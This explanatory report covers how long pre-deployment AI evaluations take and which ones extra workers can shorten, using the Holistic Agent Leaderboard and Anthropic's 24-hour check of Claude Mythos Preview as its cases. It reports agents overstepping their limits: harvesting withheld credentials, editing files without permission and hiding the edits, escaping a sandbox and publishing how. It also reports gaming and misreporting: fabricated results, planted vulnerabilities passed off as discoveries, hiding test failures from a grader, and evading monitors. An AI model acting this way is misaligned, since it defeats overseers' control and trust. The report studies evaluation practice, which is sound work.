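# Which pre-deployment AI evaluations can be shortened and which need calendar time

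## How evaluation time is measured and what sets it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Before a company releases one, its staff and usually some outside testers check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, whether it misbehaves when it works alone, and whether its safeguards hold. These checks are called pre-deployment evaluations, and they include tests done before internal deployment, when the company's own staff start to use the model. The company reports the tests in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its safeguards and remaining risks.

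The testing window, the period in which an evaluator has access to a model before its release, is short. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside assessors' windows rarely last more than a few weeks and often last only days, whereas certification in aviation or nuclear safety takes months. More machines or people would speed up only some of the work inside a window. Which parts they speed up depends mostly on which tasks must finish before others can start.

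### Four families of test, and where they fall

Automated benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software gives to the model and scores. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the model or its safeguards fail, for instance by coaxing out instructions the model should refuse to give. Studies with people measure how the model affects its users. The best-known kind is the uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without. The task is usually a safe stand-in for a dangerous one. In long tests of autonomous behaviour, the model works alone, with tools, on a job of many steps.

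The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts evaluations into types. It lists benchmarks, red teaming and controlled trials but has no separate entry for autonomous tests. This report treats them separately because of the time they take. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an extreme form of these tests, in which an agent attempts a task that would take people days or weeks and has many interdependent steps. Evaluators judge the agent by reading its logs closely instead of averaging a score over a large set of tasks.

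Faster evaluations generally give weaker evidence. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), automated tests run quickly but often give an incomplete picture of what a model can do, while expert red teaming and uplift studies take longer and come closer to real conditions.

Developers run such tests themselves, typically with a team separate from the one that builds the model. External evaluators include two research organisations, METR and Apollo Research, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI has evaluated over 30 models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. External evaluators sometimes test a model before it is final, using a version saved at some point in its training, called a checkpoint or snapshot.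 AISI has tested pre-release snapshots of Anthropic models for a tendency to sabotage safety research, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment that compared an OpenAI model with pre-release checkpoints.

The steps between training and release are fairly standard. During training, developers may run light benchmarks on checkpoints to check for sudden jumps in ability. After the model has learned to follow instructions, but before it has safeguards, evaluators look for the upper limit of its dangerous abilities. The developer then adds safeguards, and evaluators attack them. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) points out that any testing that needs the final or near-final model is on the critical path, so each day of it delays the release by a day.

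### Hours of work and calendar time

An evaluation's length can be measured in hours of work, by machines or people, or in calendar time, which is the time from start to finish. A benchmark may use a thousand machine-hours and finish in a morning. Twenty hours of work by a single expert, at eight hours a day, takes two and a half working days, and more calendar time if a weekend falls in the middle.

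Calendar time also includes work done after the tests have run. In 2024 the AI Security Institute estimated that its lightest, fully automated tests took a few days to run. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* allowed one to two weeks for the whole process, because staff still had to check the results and write them up. Adding machines would have shortened only the test runs.

Three quantities from the theory of parallel computing make this precise. Let $W$ be the total work in hours, $P$ the number of workers (machines or people) who share it, and $S$ the longest dependent chain: the slowest sequence of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Then the duration $T$ satisfies

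$$T \ge \max\left(\frac{W}{P},\ S\right).$$

In one hour, $P$ workers can do at most $P$ hours of work, so they need at least $W/P$ hours to do all of it. The steps of the chain must be done one after another, which takes $S$ hours however many workers there are. The evaluation therefore takes at least the larger of $W/P$ and $S$ hours.

Amdahl's law is a close relative. Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, was arguing against the idea that many processors side by side would replace one fast one. He observed that "housekeeping" (moving data about) took up some 40% of the instructions that computers executed, that clever design might halve this share but hardly do better, and that it seemed to be sequential. On that basis he put the most that parallel machines could gain at five to seven times the sequential speed. His paper contains no equations. In the form that later writers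 gave the law, if a share $s$ of the work must run alone, $P$ workers finish sooner by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/P},$$

which can never exceed $1/s$.

If 1,000 hours of tests contain a 20-hour chain, $s$ is 0.02. The two formulas differ in that the lower bound assumes other tests can run alongside the chain, while Amdahl's law assumes they wait until it is done.

| Workers | $W/P$ | Lower bound on duration | Duration by Amdahl's law | Speedup by Amdahl's law |
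|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 hours | 100 hours | 118 hours | 8.5 times |
| 50 | 20 hours | 20 hours | 39.6 hours | 25 times |
| 500 | 2 hours | 20 hours | 22 hours | 45.5 times |

With 50 workers, the testing can finish in 20 hours with nobody idle, since one worker takes the chain and the other 49 do 20 hours each of the remaining 980. Beyond 50 workers, which is the ratio $W/S$, only a shorter chain can lower the bound. If no task depended on another, 500 workers could finish in two hours. Because of the chain, they still need 20 hours, and the evaluator pays for 10,000 worker-hours to get 1,000 hours of testing.

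Real schedules are longer than either formula predicts because workers need briefing and get in each other's way. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver about 1.8 times the performance. Human testers are also not interchangeable, and extra machines cannot replace a specialist such as a virologist.

A standard objection to Amdahl's pessimism is that people with bigger machines seldom do the old job faster and instead do a bigger job in the same time. Likewise, extra capacity can make an evaluation broader even when it can't make it shorter. In 20 hours, 500 workers could get through 10,000 hours of tests, ten times as many as in the example, provided that no chain among them is longer than 20 hours.

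### Delays that extra workers do not remove

Some chains of dependent steps occur within a single model run. An agent on a long task reads the result of one action before it chooses the next, so each step must wait for the previous one to end. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks three times each, for 756 independent runs, with a limit of 2 to 12 hours per run depending on the task. With enough machines, all 756 could run at once, but the study would still take as long as its longest run. Faster chips would reduce that time by shortening each step.

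Cutting runs short changes what the test measures. In a set of coding experiments, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) found that the session limit stopped 12.6% of a larger model's runs in one setting, compared with 0.3% of a smaller model's runs on a workstation. The larger model's score therefore depended partly on how well it used the available time.

Some evaluations also need calendar time because they depend on human or biological processes, such as learning or cell growth, whose speed the tester does not control. A study of how a month of chatbot use changes people takes at least a month, however many participants it has. Adding participants makes the result more precise, but recruiting them may well make the study longer.

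*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) separates two activities that the term "red teaming" often covers: searching efficiently within a stated threat model (a description of who might do what harm, and how), and discovering kinds of harm that nobody has listed. Automation suits the first. The total work $W$ is unknown for the second, so the formula above cannot determine when the search is complete.

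*Fuzzing*, by Böhme and Falk, examines software security tools that look for bugs by feeding generated inputs to other programs. Twice as many machines found the same known bugs in half the time, but each additional new bug found within the same 24 hours might require another doubling. At that rate, finding ten more would take about a thousand times as many machines. The exact rate should not be applied to language models, because they are not ordinary programs and human red teamers are not random generators. But the asymmetry is plausible for any search in which the easy finds come first, and it means that quickly rediscovering known failures is weak evidence of how many unknown ones remain.

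The last cause is that some steps have to wait for earlier results. Evaluators cannot test a safeguard until the developer has built it, and the developer may not know which safeguards to build until the capability results are in. If a safeguard fails, someone fixes it and the test starts again. The Frontier Model Forum also advises repeating safeguard evaluations whenever the mitigations or the mix of training data change. Each round lengthens $S$, and nobody knows beforehand how many rounds there will be.

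Evaluators also build in such waits on purpose, to save effort. The AI Security Institute's 2024 scheme had three tiers: automated tests that ran in a few days, a standard tier with manual work and some red teaming that took one to two weeks, and an elevated tier that took several weeks and could include uplift studies. A worrying result in one tier triggered the next, so a harmless model would finish early while a dangerous one would go through all three in sequence. The scheme is therefore slowest for the models whose findings matter most and whose release dates matter least. The institute called the tiers a work in progress.

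### Three ways to shorten a window

The obvious way to save time is to split the work among machines or people and run the parts at the same time. This barely affects the validity of a benchmark with independent questions, but it can considerably reduce the validity of an investigation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses evaluators who work inside a developer's offices, and notes that a larger team can cover more in less time by examining several areas at once. It also warns that a hard deadline may discourage evaluators from following up an unexpected finding if that would delay the planned work. Parallel teams have a related weakness, because one team's findings come too late to shape tests that another has already begun. An evaluator could also run all of AISI's tiers at once, without waiting for a trigger, but would then have to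 run the slow ones every time and design them without the clues from the fast ones.

When no more workers are available, better access can reduce the work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that evaluators can partly cope with a short window if they can see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words, because their estimates then vary less and they need fewer samples. This lowers $W$ but not $S$. The benefit is limited because evaluators usually need extra time to use extra access.

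A second way is to prepare before the model exists. AISI writes, reviews and approves its experiments, and drafts its reports, before it receives the model. This removes whole steps from the evaluation window. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) argues that evaluators and red teamers can prepare better if they know when training will end. Fixing plans in advance also makes it harder to adjust a test afterwards until it gives a welcome result.

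Tests prepared in advance are designed for the model people expected. If the actual model has a new ability, or the prepared tasks are too easy for it, evaluators have to design new tests during the window. Charnock and colleagues find that in windows of three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to do that or even to rerun tests that failed. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and settings, cannot be done in advance either, because it needs the model. AISI's plans therefore covered how staff would go about elicitation and left the final prompts open. The Frontier Model Forum adds that evaluators often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it, so a plan fixed in advance is sometimes a hindrance.

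The remaining way is to replace a slow test with a faster proxy, on the assumption that the two agree. A developer might compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that has already passed slower tests, and conclude that the new model is no more dangerous if its scores are lower. The Frontier Model Forum says that such comparisons take days and often suffice for models behind the frontier or only slightly ahead of their predecessors. Slow studies can then take place outside the pre-deployment period. The Forum suggests running uplift studies periodically to gauge risk across models, instead of repeating them for each release.

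An earlier version of the model can serve as a proxy too. AISI considered doing most of its testing on versions that were available sooner and similar enough to the final one, but acknowledged that nobody had defined "similar enough". Apollo Research recommends testing checkpoints because a test of the final model may be insufficient. Checkpoint tests may catch a tendency to scheme (to pursue goals while concealing them) that later training hides. They can also run while training continues, so they need not delay a release. But good results on a checkpoint don't show that the final model is safe, because the training in between can add abilities as well as hide them.

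The risk of using a fast test as a proxy for a slow one is that the two may disagree. The evidence that they agree comes from past models on which someone ran both, so it is weakest for a model that differs from those, which is the case pre-deployment testing exists to catch. AISI left open how far a lower tier's results could substitute for a higher tier's, and warned that a quick test might find nothing where the slow one would have found something. Measuring how often that happens requires continuing to run some of the slow tests.

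## Automated benchmarks: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Extra machines probably speed up automated benchmarks more than any other kind of pre-deployment test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University, is a useful case because its team published how they arranged the runs, what they paid and what went wrong. HAL tests agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks in many steps. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic around the model.

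In October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported 21,730 rollouts, where a rollout is one agent's attempt at one task. The rollouts covered nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. They cost about $40,000 in total, a little under two dollars each. The team cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. The conference version (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) has the same totals. By November 2026, Princeton University's leaderboard website listed 26,597 rollouts, but the team had paused adding new models and was working on measuring agents' reliability.

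### Why benchmark tasks can run side by side

For each task, the HAL software creates a separate virtual machine or container (a sealed-off environment that behaves like its own computer), copies in the task's files and the agent's code, and starts the agent. It logs every call to the model, enforces any time limit, grades the answer, and deletes the machine. No task depends on the result of another, so the longest series of steps that must run in order is a single task, from set-up to grading.

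If each of the 21,730 rollouts took ten minutes, running them all would take 151 days on one machine and just over seven hours on 500. In principle, adding machines would keep shortening the job until every rollout had its own machine and the whole job took ten minutes.

Epoch AI, a research group, timed SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. The full set took 62 to 73 minutes on one machine with 32 processor cores, depending on the model. Another team had earlier needed several days for 300 similar tasks, and several hours once it spread them over 32 machines. Epoch AI's run was fast partly because its staff had already built and stored the software environment for every task. Building those environments for the first time can take several hours and about 280 GB of storage, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *SWE-bench Verified* guide.

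### What still limits the speed

When every task has its own machine, a benchmark takes as long as its slowest task. Test designers usually limit that time with caps. Epoch AI allowed each task 300,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and HAL's general-purpose scaffold stopped after 200 steps. CORE-Bench, a HAL benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, left out papers whose code took longer than 45 minutes to run. Such caps keep a benchmark short by excluding long work, so single runs lasting many hours need a different kind of test. The caps can also affect the score.

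Rate limits are often the tighter constraint. Companies that sell access to models cap how much each customer can use per minute, and Epoch AI's one-hour runs used roughly two million tokens a minute. Under a limit of 200,000, a run of 125 million tokens would take at least ten hours on any number of machines. Kapoor and colleagues quickly hit such limits with every provider, and found that evaluators have to run tests one after another or negotiate special access. Some scaffolds also failed silently when they hit a limit, and the benchmark counted the failure as a wrong answer, so running too many tests in parallel can make a model look weaker than it is. A developer testing its own model can set its own limits, though it still needs enough chips, while an external evaluator depends on the access the developer allows.

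Some tasks share an environment even when each has its own machine. Online Mind2Web, another HAL benchmark, sends agents to 136 live websites, which can change or block automated visitors. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, a search tool rejected requests from at least one agent because it had made too many. Shared hardware also has limits. The UK AI Security Institute recommends running no more than 32 containers at a time on one machine.

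Running tasks in parallel doesn't make them cheaper. The average cost of testing one agent ranged from $13 on the cheapest HAL benchmark to $452 on Online Mind2Web. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most expensive models, on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. They could afford only one run for most other combinations, so they couldn't use repeat runs to estimate uncertainty.

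### Using fewer items

The other way to save is to run fewer tasks, at the price of a less certain score. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent items, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

About 95% of the time, the measured score falls within two standard errors of the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar items.

| Items | Standard error at a score of 50% | Standard error at a score of 90% |
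|---|---|---|
| 45 | 7.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, and many agent benchmarks are at the small end of the table. The version of CORE-Bench that HAL used has 45 tasks. The best agent in the paper solved 23 and the runner-up solved 19, a gap of nine percentage points, but each score has a standard error of more than seven points.

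The formula assumes that the items are a random sample. Evaluators can often do better by choosing them, and the usual method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies it to language models, giving each item a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. In the common two-parameter form, a model of ability $\theta$ answers correctly with probability

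$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

An item is most informative when its discrimination is high and its difficulty is close to the ability of the model being tested. An item that nearly every model passes does little to distinguish between models.

Results from 2026 suggest large savings. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted item response models to 192 language models' answers to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. About ten well-chosen items were enough to recover the scores on several of the benchmarks, at 1 to 3% of the usual cost and with less error than random subsets of the same size. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) judged short tests by how well they reproduced the full test's ranking of models. The short tests cost at least 80% less on every benchmark where the rank correlation could exceed 0.90 (1 means identical rankings).

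Simple random selection is a fair baseline for these methods. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), random subsets of 40 tasks had an error of 3.5 points relative to the full score. A fixed set of 40 randomly chosen tasks needs 17% as many runs as the full evaluation.

A release decision can depend on whether a score crosses a threshold, so a correct ranking may not be enough. The difficulty estimates also come from earlier models, and there are few earlier agents to draw on. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) uses ten agent benchmarks, each with published results for 12 to 101 agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) recommends reduced sets for routine leaderboard updates and full runs at "major capability transitions". A new frontier model may well be such a transition, so short tests seem better suited to checkpoints and repeat tests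 than to the main evaluation before release.

Cutting items from a benchmark also saves less time than money. If all the tasks run in parallel, dropping half of them shortens the run only if the slowest task is dropped or a rate limit was delaying the rest. Adaptive selection, which picks each item based on the answers so far, can even lengthen the run because the items must run one after another. Ten one-hour agent tasks chosen this way would take ten hours, while a fixed set of any number of one-hour tasks could finish in one hour if run in parallel. A fixed subset is therefore usually better for agent evaluations when time is short.

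### What the transcripts showed

Because a precise score can still be wrong, Kapoor and colleagues checked theirs by examining 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks, about a tenth of the number of rollouts in the study. They used Docent, a tool in which a language model (here GPT-5) searches transcripts for behaviour that the researchers have described. People wrote and refined the descriptions, but the first reading was fully automated. People then checked 116 of the transcripts that GPT-5 had flagged and agreed with 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags on three benchmarks. These checks measured false alarms but not how much GPT-5 had missed, which is much harder to establish in long transcripts.

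Some agents took shortcuts. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, agents found the official answers online, though at least some did not use them. On CORE-Bench, agents that couldn't get a paper's code to run sometimes typed in plausible results by hand. The tests also had problems. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

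The most expensive problem the team found was in TAU-bench Airline, which simulates airline customer service. Its official scaffold showed agents worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that scaffold and had to discard the results.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues later found errors in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks, including mistakes in the database and official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy. Language models proposed the suspect tasks and people checked each one. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five of its attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is 10.4 of 50 tasks before and 10 of 25 after, so agents had almost never solved the faulty tasks in all five attempts. The errors were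 real, but the researchers had looked for them among tasks with very low success rates, which made a large rise likely.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) calculates how many transcripts such a check needs for four types of flaw, including leaked answers and broken tools. If a share $r$ of transcripts contains a flaw and a reader notices it with probability $s$, the chance of finding none in $n$ transcripts is $(1-rs)^n$. The researchers assumed that people notice 80% of flaws and automated scanners 50%. To rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more, a person then has to read about 75 transcripts without finding a flaw, and a scanner about 120. At half an hour each, 75 transcripts would take one person most of a week, and the result holds for only one combination of benchmark and model. A scanner can read its 120 in parallel,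 but in the study its performance varied substantially between benchmarks and types of flaw.

### The work that stays slow

Building a good benchmark takes skilled people a long time, but they can do it before the model exists. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how professional developers screened tasks for fair tests and clear instructions. The CORE-Bench team ran every paper's code by hand three times to establish the range of correct answers. Connecting a single benchmark to an evaluator's software could take one person a week before HAL's common interface reduced that to hours. Evaluators can also use older models to estimate each task's difficulty and look for faulty tasks in advance.

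Repairing a benchmark is harder to finish in advance, because some faults appear only when a strong model takes the test. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published by the HAL team in December 2025, describes an example. The team had measured Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, at 42% with their standard scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and that some of the grading was wrong. Switching to Claude Code raised the score to 78%. The team then accepted correct answers on eight tasks that the automatic grader had handled badly and removed a ninth that was no longer possible, which raised the score to 95%. Confirming all this took three days. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%, and few got far enough to expose the grading errors.

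The jump from 42% to 78% came from better elicitation. Older models would have been a poor guide to it, since Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with the HAL team's scaffold than with Claude Code. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In 21 of 36 comparisons in the HAL paper, a higher reasoning setting failed to improve accuracy. When Epoch AI adopted better scaffolds, environments and token limits for *SWE-bench Verified* in February 2026, scores rose significantly and staff had to retest key models. Evaluators can at least prepare several scaffolds before a model arrives. On CORE-Bench, a developer with time for only one afternoon's run might have reported 42% for a model that could do 95% of the valid tasks. A similar error would be serious in a test for a dangerous capability.

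Someone also has to interpret the scores. On several web benchmarks, an agent that declines to answer and an agent that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero. On TAU-bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's rules about four times as often. Evaluators can write the criteria for such a comparison beforehand and have a language model apply them to thousands of transcripts. People still have to check its judgements and decide whether the behaviour matters for release, and they can't start until the new model's transcripts exist.

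## A 24-hour test before internal use: Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself 24 hours to decide whether its staff could safely start using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It later released the model only to selected partners for defensive work, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published on 7 April, describes both the 24-hour test and what it missed, and so gives an unusually full public account of how well such a short test worked.

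Internal use carries its own risks because staff let models act as agents on company systems. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Mythos Preview does a lot of coding and data generation inside the company. Its access would let it attempt most of the harms the company considers, such as undermining safety research or planting hidden flaws in code. Staff could start using earlier models as soon as a snapshot had done well enough on tests during training. Mythos Preview had improved so much during training that Anthropic added a 24-hour test before internal use.

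### A dozen assessments in one day

For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first deployable version out of agentic tools such as Claude Code and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel. They included:

- an automated behavioural audit, in which one model puts the new model through invented scenarios and another scores its behaviour, plus a version that suppressed the new model's internal signs of suspecting a test
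- tests of skills that would help a model evade safeguards
- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous capabilities
- measurements of how well the model reasons without writing its reasoning down
- a replay of a week of real prompts from the company's internal coding agents
- a review of the model's recent behaviour in training
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's root cryptographic keys.

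The assessments could overlap, but the remaining steps had to follow in order. The team combined the results into one recommendation, research leaders reviewed it, and the company then lifted the block. Staff got access on 24 February.

The team found no evidence that the model consistently pursued goals of its own. It refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure, and once it told the user about a malicious hidden instruction instead of following it. There were also some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at carrying out a secret side task without alerting a monitor, and it could do more reasoning without leaving a written trace. It sometimes falsely claimed to have carried out steps or knowingly submitted wrong proofs. The team recommended going ahead with internal use.

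### What came out in use

Anthropic then observed what it calls "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal use, nearly all with versions earlier than the final one. When asked to end a single evaluation job, one version shut down similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. In several cases, the model searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In one case, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the version history.

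Probably the best-known incident happened in a behavioural test of a version that staff were already using. A simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, and then published details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Anthropic is fairly confident that in these cases the model was trying to finish its task by unacceptable means and had no separate hidden aim. If so, the 24-hour test's conclusion about misaligned goals was correct. But Anthropic also acknowledged that when it first let staff use these versions, it did not know how much risk they posed, and that the test had caught none of the most concerning behaviours.

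Its retrospective gives several reasons. In the automated audit, another model simulates much of the tested model's environment, including user messages and command results, and it is hard to keep the simulation convincing over a very long session. The worst incidents tended to come from long sessions on networked computers. Many of the behaviours were also rare, so testers would have needed many transcripts to see them. Because only a few people had access, the model was used for fewer kinds of work. The deadline also led testers to focus more on the most blatant failures. Anthropic concluded that the team should have rehearsed on an earlier snapshot of the model to sort out technical problems.

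More time would have allowed more samples and a less hurried search, but it would not by itself have made the simulated sessions more convincing or given the testers more varied work.

### The rule of three

The number of samples needed to catch a rare behaviour follows from the formula that Mohl and colleagues used for benchmark flaws, if the reader misses nothing. When a share $p$ of independent outputs shows the behaviour, $n$ outputs contain no example with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that must equal 0.05:

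$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is very close to $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. Statisticians call it the rule of three. A sample of $3/p$ outputs contains three examples on average, and about one such sample in twenty contains none. Conversely, an evaluator who sees no example in $n$ outputs can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$.

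Anthropic uses software to review records of internal use after the fact, which it calls offline monitoring. For Mythos Preview, mostly in its earlier versions, the software found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). It found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. In some of those cases, the model had planted a vulnerability in the software it was examining and then presented it as a discovery. By the rule of three, a random sample would need at least 30,000 completions to catch the first kind of behaviour and at least 1.5 million to catch the second. These are minimums because Anthropic gives only upper limits for the rates.

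| Rate of the behaviour | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 2,300 samples | Chance of seeing it in 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 21% | almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 2% | 63% |
| 0.0002% | 1.5 million | 0.5% | 18% |

The full behavioural audit in the system card consisted of 2,300 sessions, but Anthropic did not publish the size of the 24-hour version. The table gives a sense of scale but not the audit's real chance of success, because an audit session differs from a random completion. One session can contain dozens of conversations, and the scenarios are designed to give the model opportunities to misbehave.

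Real completions are also not independent. A model that meets a blocked command may try five ways round it in a row, so an evaluator learns less from 1,000 completions in ten sessions than from 1,000 in separate sessions. One example is often too few to understand a behaviour. A 95% chance of seeing at least five requires about $9.2/p$ completions, or 92,000 if the behaviour occurs in 0.01% of them.

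Even so, checking the samples is probably harder than producing them. A developer could generate 1.5 million completions in 24 hours, or about 17 a second, by using more machines. But if the monitoring software wrongly flagged one completion in a thousand, it would produce 1,500 false alarms alongside perhaps three real cases. At five minutes each, those would take 125 hours to read. A large team could finish that in a day, but a small trusted group could not.

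### Why the setting matters more than the number

More machines help only if the samples come from situations in which the behaviour can occur. Suppose a share $q$ of outputs involves a trigger, such as a missing password, and the model misbehaves with probability $r$ when the trigger is present and never otherwise. The overall rate is then $p = qr$. If the trigger appears in one output in a thousand and the model misbehaves one time in ten when it does, $p$ is 0.01%, and random sampling needs about 30,000 outputs. An evaluator who knows the trigger and includes it every time needs about 30.

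Anthropic found that the model tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked the access it needed for a task, or when an outage or bug blocked its work. Testers can recreate both once they know these conditions matter, but that was much harder to know before the model was in use.

Training did provide a hint. Anthropic's software reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from throughout training. In about 0.05% of episodes the model tried to get past network restrictions, and in about 0.2% it gave itself more access after being blocked. By the rule of three, 6,000 and 1,500 episodes respectively would have been enough to see these behaviours, so training supplied far more samples than necessary. But training tasks differ from everyday work, and Anthropic couldn't tell how such behaviour would carry over.

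A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Analysis of Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model released in May, reports that the model very consistently rated real internal transcripts as more realistic than test transcripts, apart from one narrow group of tests. When researchers suppressed Opus 4.8's internal signs of suspicion, its behaviour changed only moderately, so such suspicion may not be a large source of error at present. Running the same test on more machines would repeat any error it does cause.

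The replay of a week of real prompts probably came closest to everyday work. However, those prompts must have come from jobs that staff had given to earlier models, so they include few of the new uses that Mythos Preview's greater abilities make possible. Anthropic attributes most of the model's added risk to those abilities and new uses.

Varied, realistic work comes mainly from people doing their jobs, and it arrives only as fast as they do them. Gathering this evidence therefore takes calendar time, even for a company with plenty of computers. If staff produced 100,000 completions a day, it would take 15 days to accumulate 1.5 million for monitoring software to review. Giving more staff access would speed this up, but it would also expose more company systems to a model that was supposed to pass the test first.

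### Remedies and the case for a coarse check

Anthropic plans to rehearse future tests on earlier snapshots and to run more of them inside the agentic tools that staff use. It has also made the behavioural audit more realistic by letting the auditing model give the model under test copies of the company's internal code and real tools on an isolated computer. Some scenarios continue real sessions in which an earlier model did something worrying.

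Anthropic points out a drawback of the last of these changes. Tests built from past incidents are best at finding repeats of those incidents, so a new model that behaves just as badly in different situations will look safer than it is.

Anthropic says that the 24-hour test was only a coarse check for the most acute risks, that it was still worth having, and that the company will repeat it for future models. One could argue that the test did more harm than good, because it let staff go ahead with a reassurance it couldn't support, but it can catch common failures. If a model tried to steal its own weights in one out of ten suitable situations, about 30 independent trials would give a 95% chance of finding out, and a team can easily run those in a day. A model that behaved like that should not get access to company systems at all, so finding out first is worth a one-day delay. *What Anthropic's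 Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the new review as an important and overlooked detail.

The value of such a check depends on what happens after a model passes. Anthropic kept monitoring, found the incidents, and changed the model's training several times in response, and it believes the final version is greatly improved. But offline monitoring finds an action only after the model has taken it, which is tolerable for a deleted job but much less so for stolen weights. The *Alignment Risk Update* acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but judged that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

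### Later models in 2026

It is unclear whether Anthropic kept its promise to repeat the test. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 in May, Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.1 in September have no section on such a test. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the November card for the next model part by part in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and none of his headings mentions one. Anthropic may still have run the test, since a one-day check may not get its own heading. It is also unclear whether Anthropic lengthened or changed the test for any of these models or for Claude Opus 5.5.

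The cards show that the behavioural audit grew from 2,300 sessions for Mythos Preview to 2,600 for Opus 4.8, about 2,900 for Fable 5 and about 4,100 for Fable 5.1. By the rule of three, the lowest rate of a behaviour that the audit would probably catch fell from 0.13% to 0.07% of sessions. The gain is modest because the behaviours in question appear in fewer than 0.01% of completions, so better scenarios probably matter more than extra sessions.

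Monitored internal use continued to reveal behaviour that an auditor might not have thought to look for. In one case, an automatic grader kept telling Opus 4.8 to continue because some tests were failing. The grader could see only the most recent part of the record, so the model set out to produce enough clean output to push the word "failed" out of view. Anthropic judged the worst examples from Opus 4.8 less concerning than those from Mythos Preview, but added that staff had used Opus 4.8 less before release, which may explain part of the difference. A month without incidents is weaker evidence if staff used the model only lightly.

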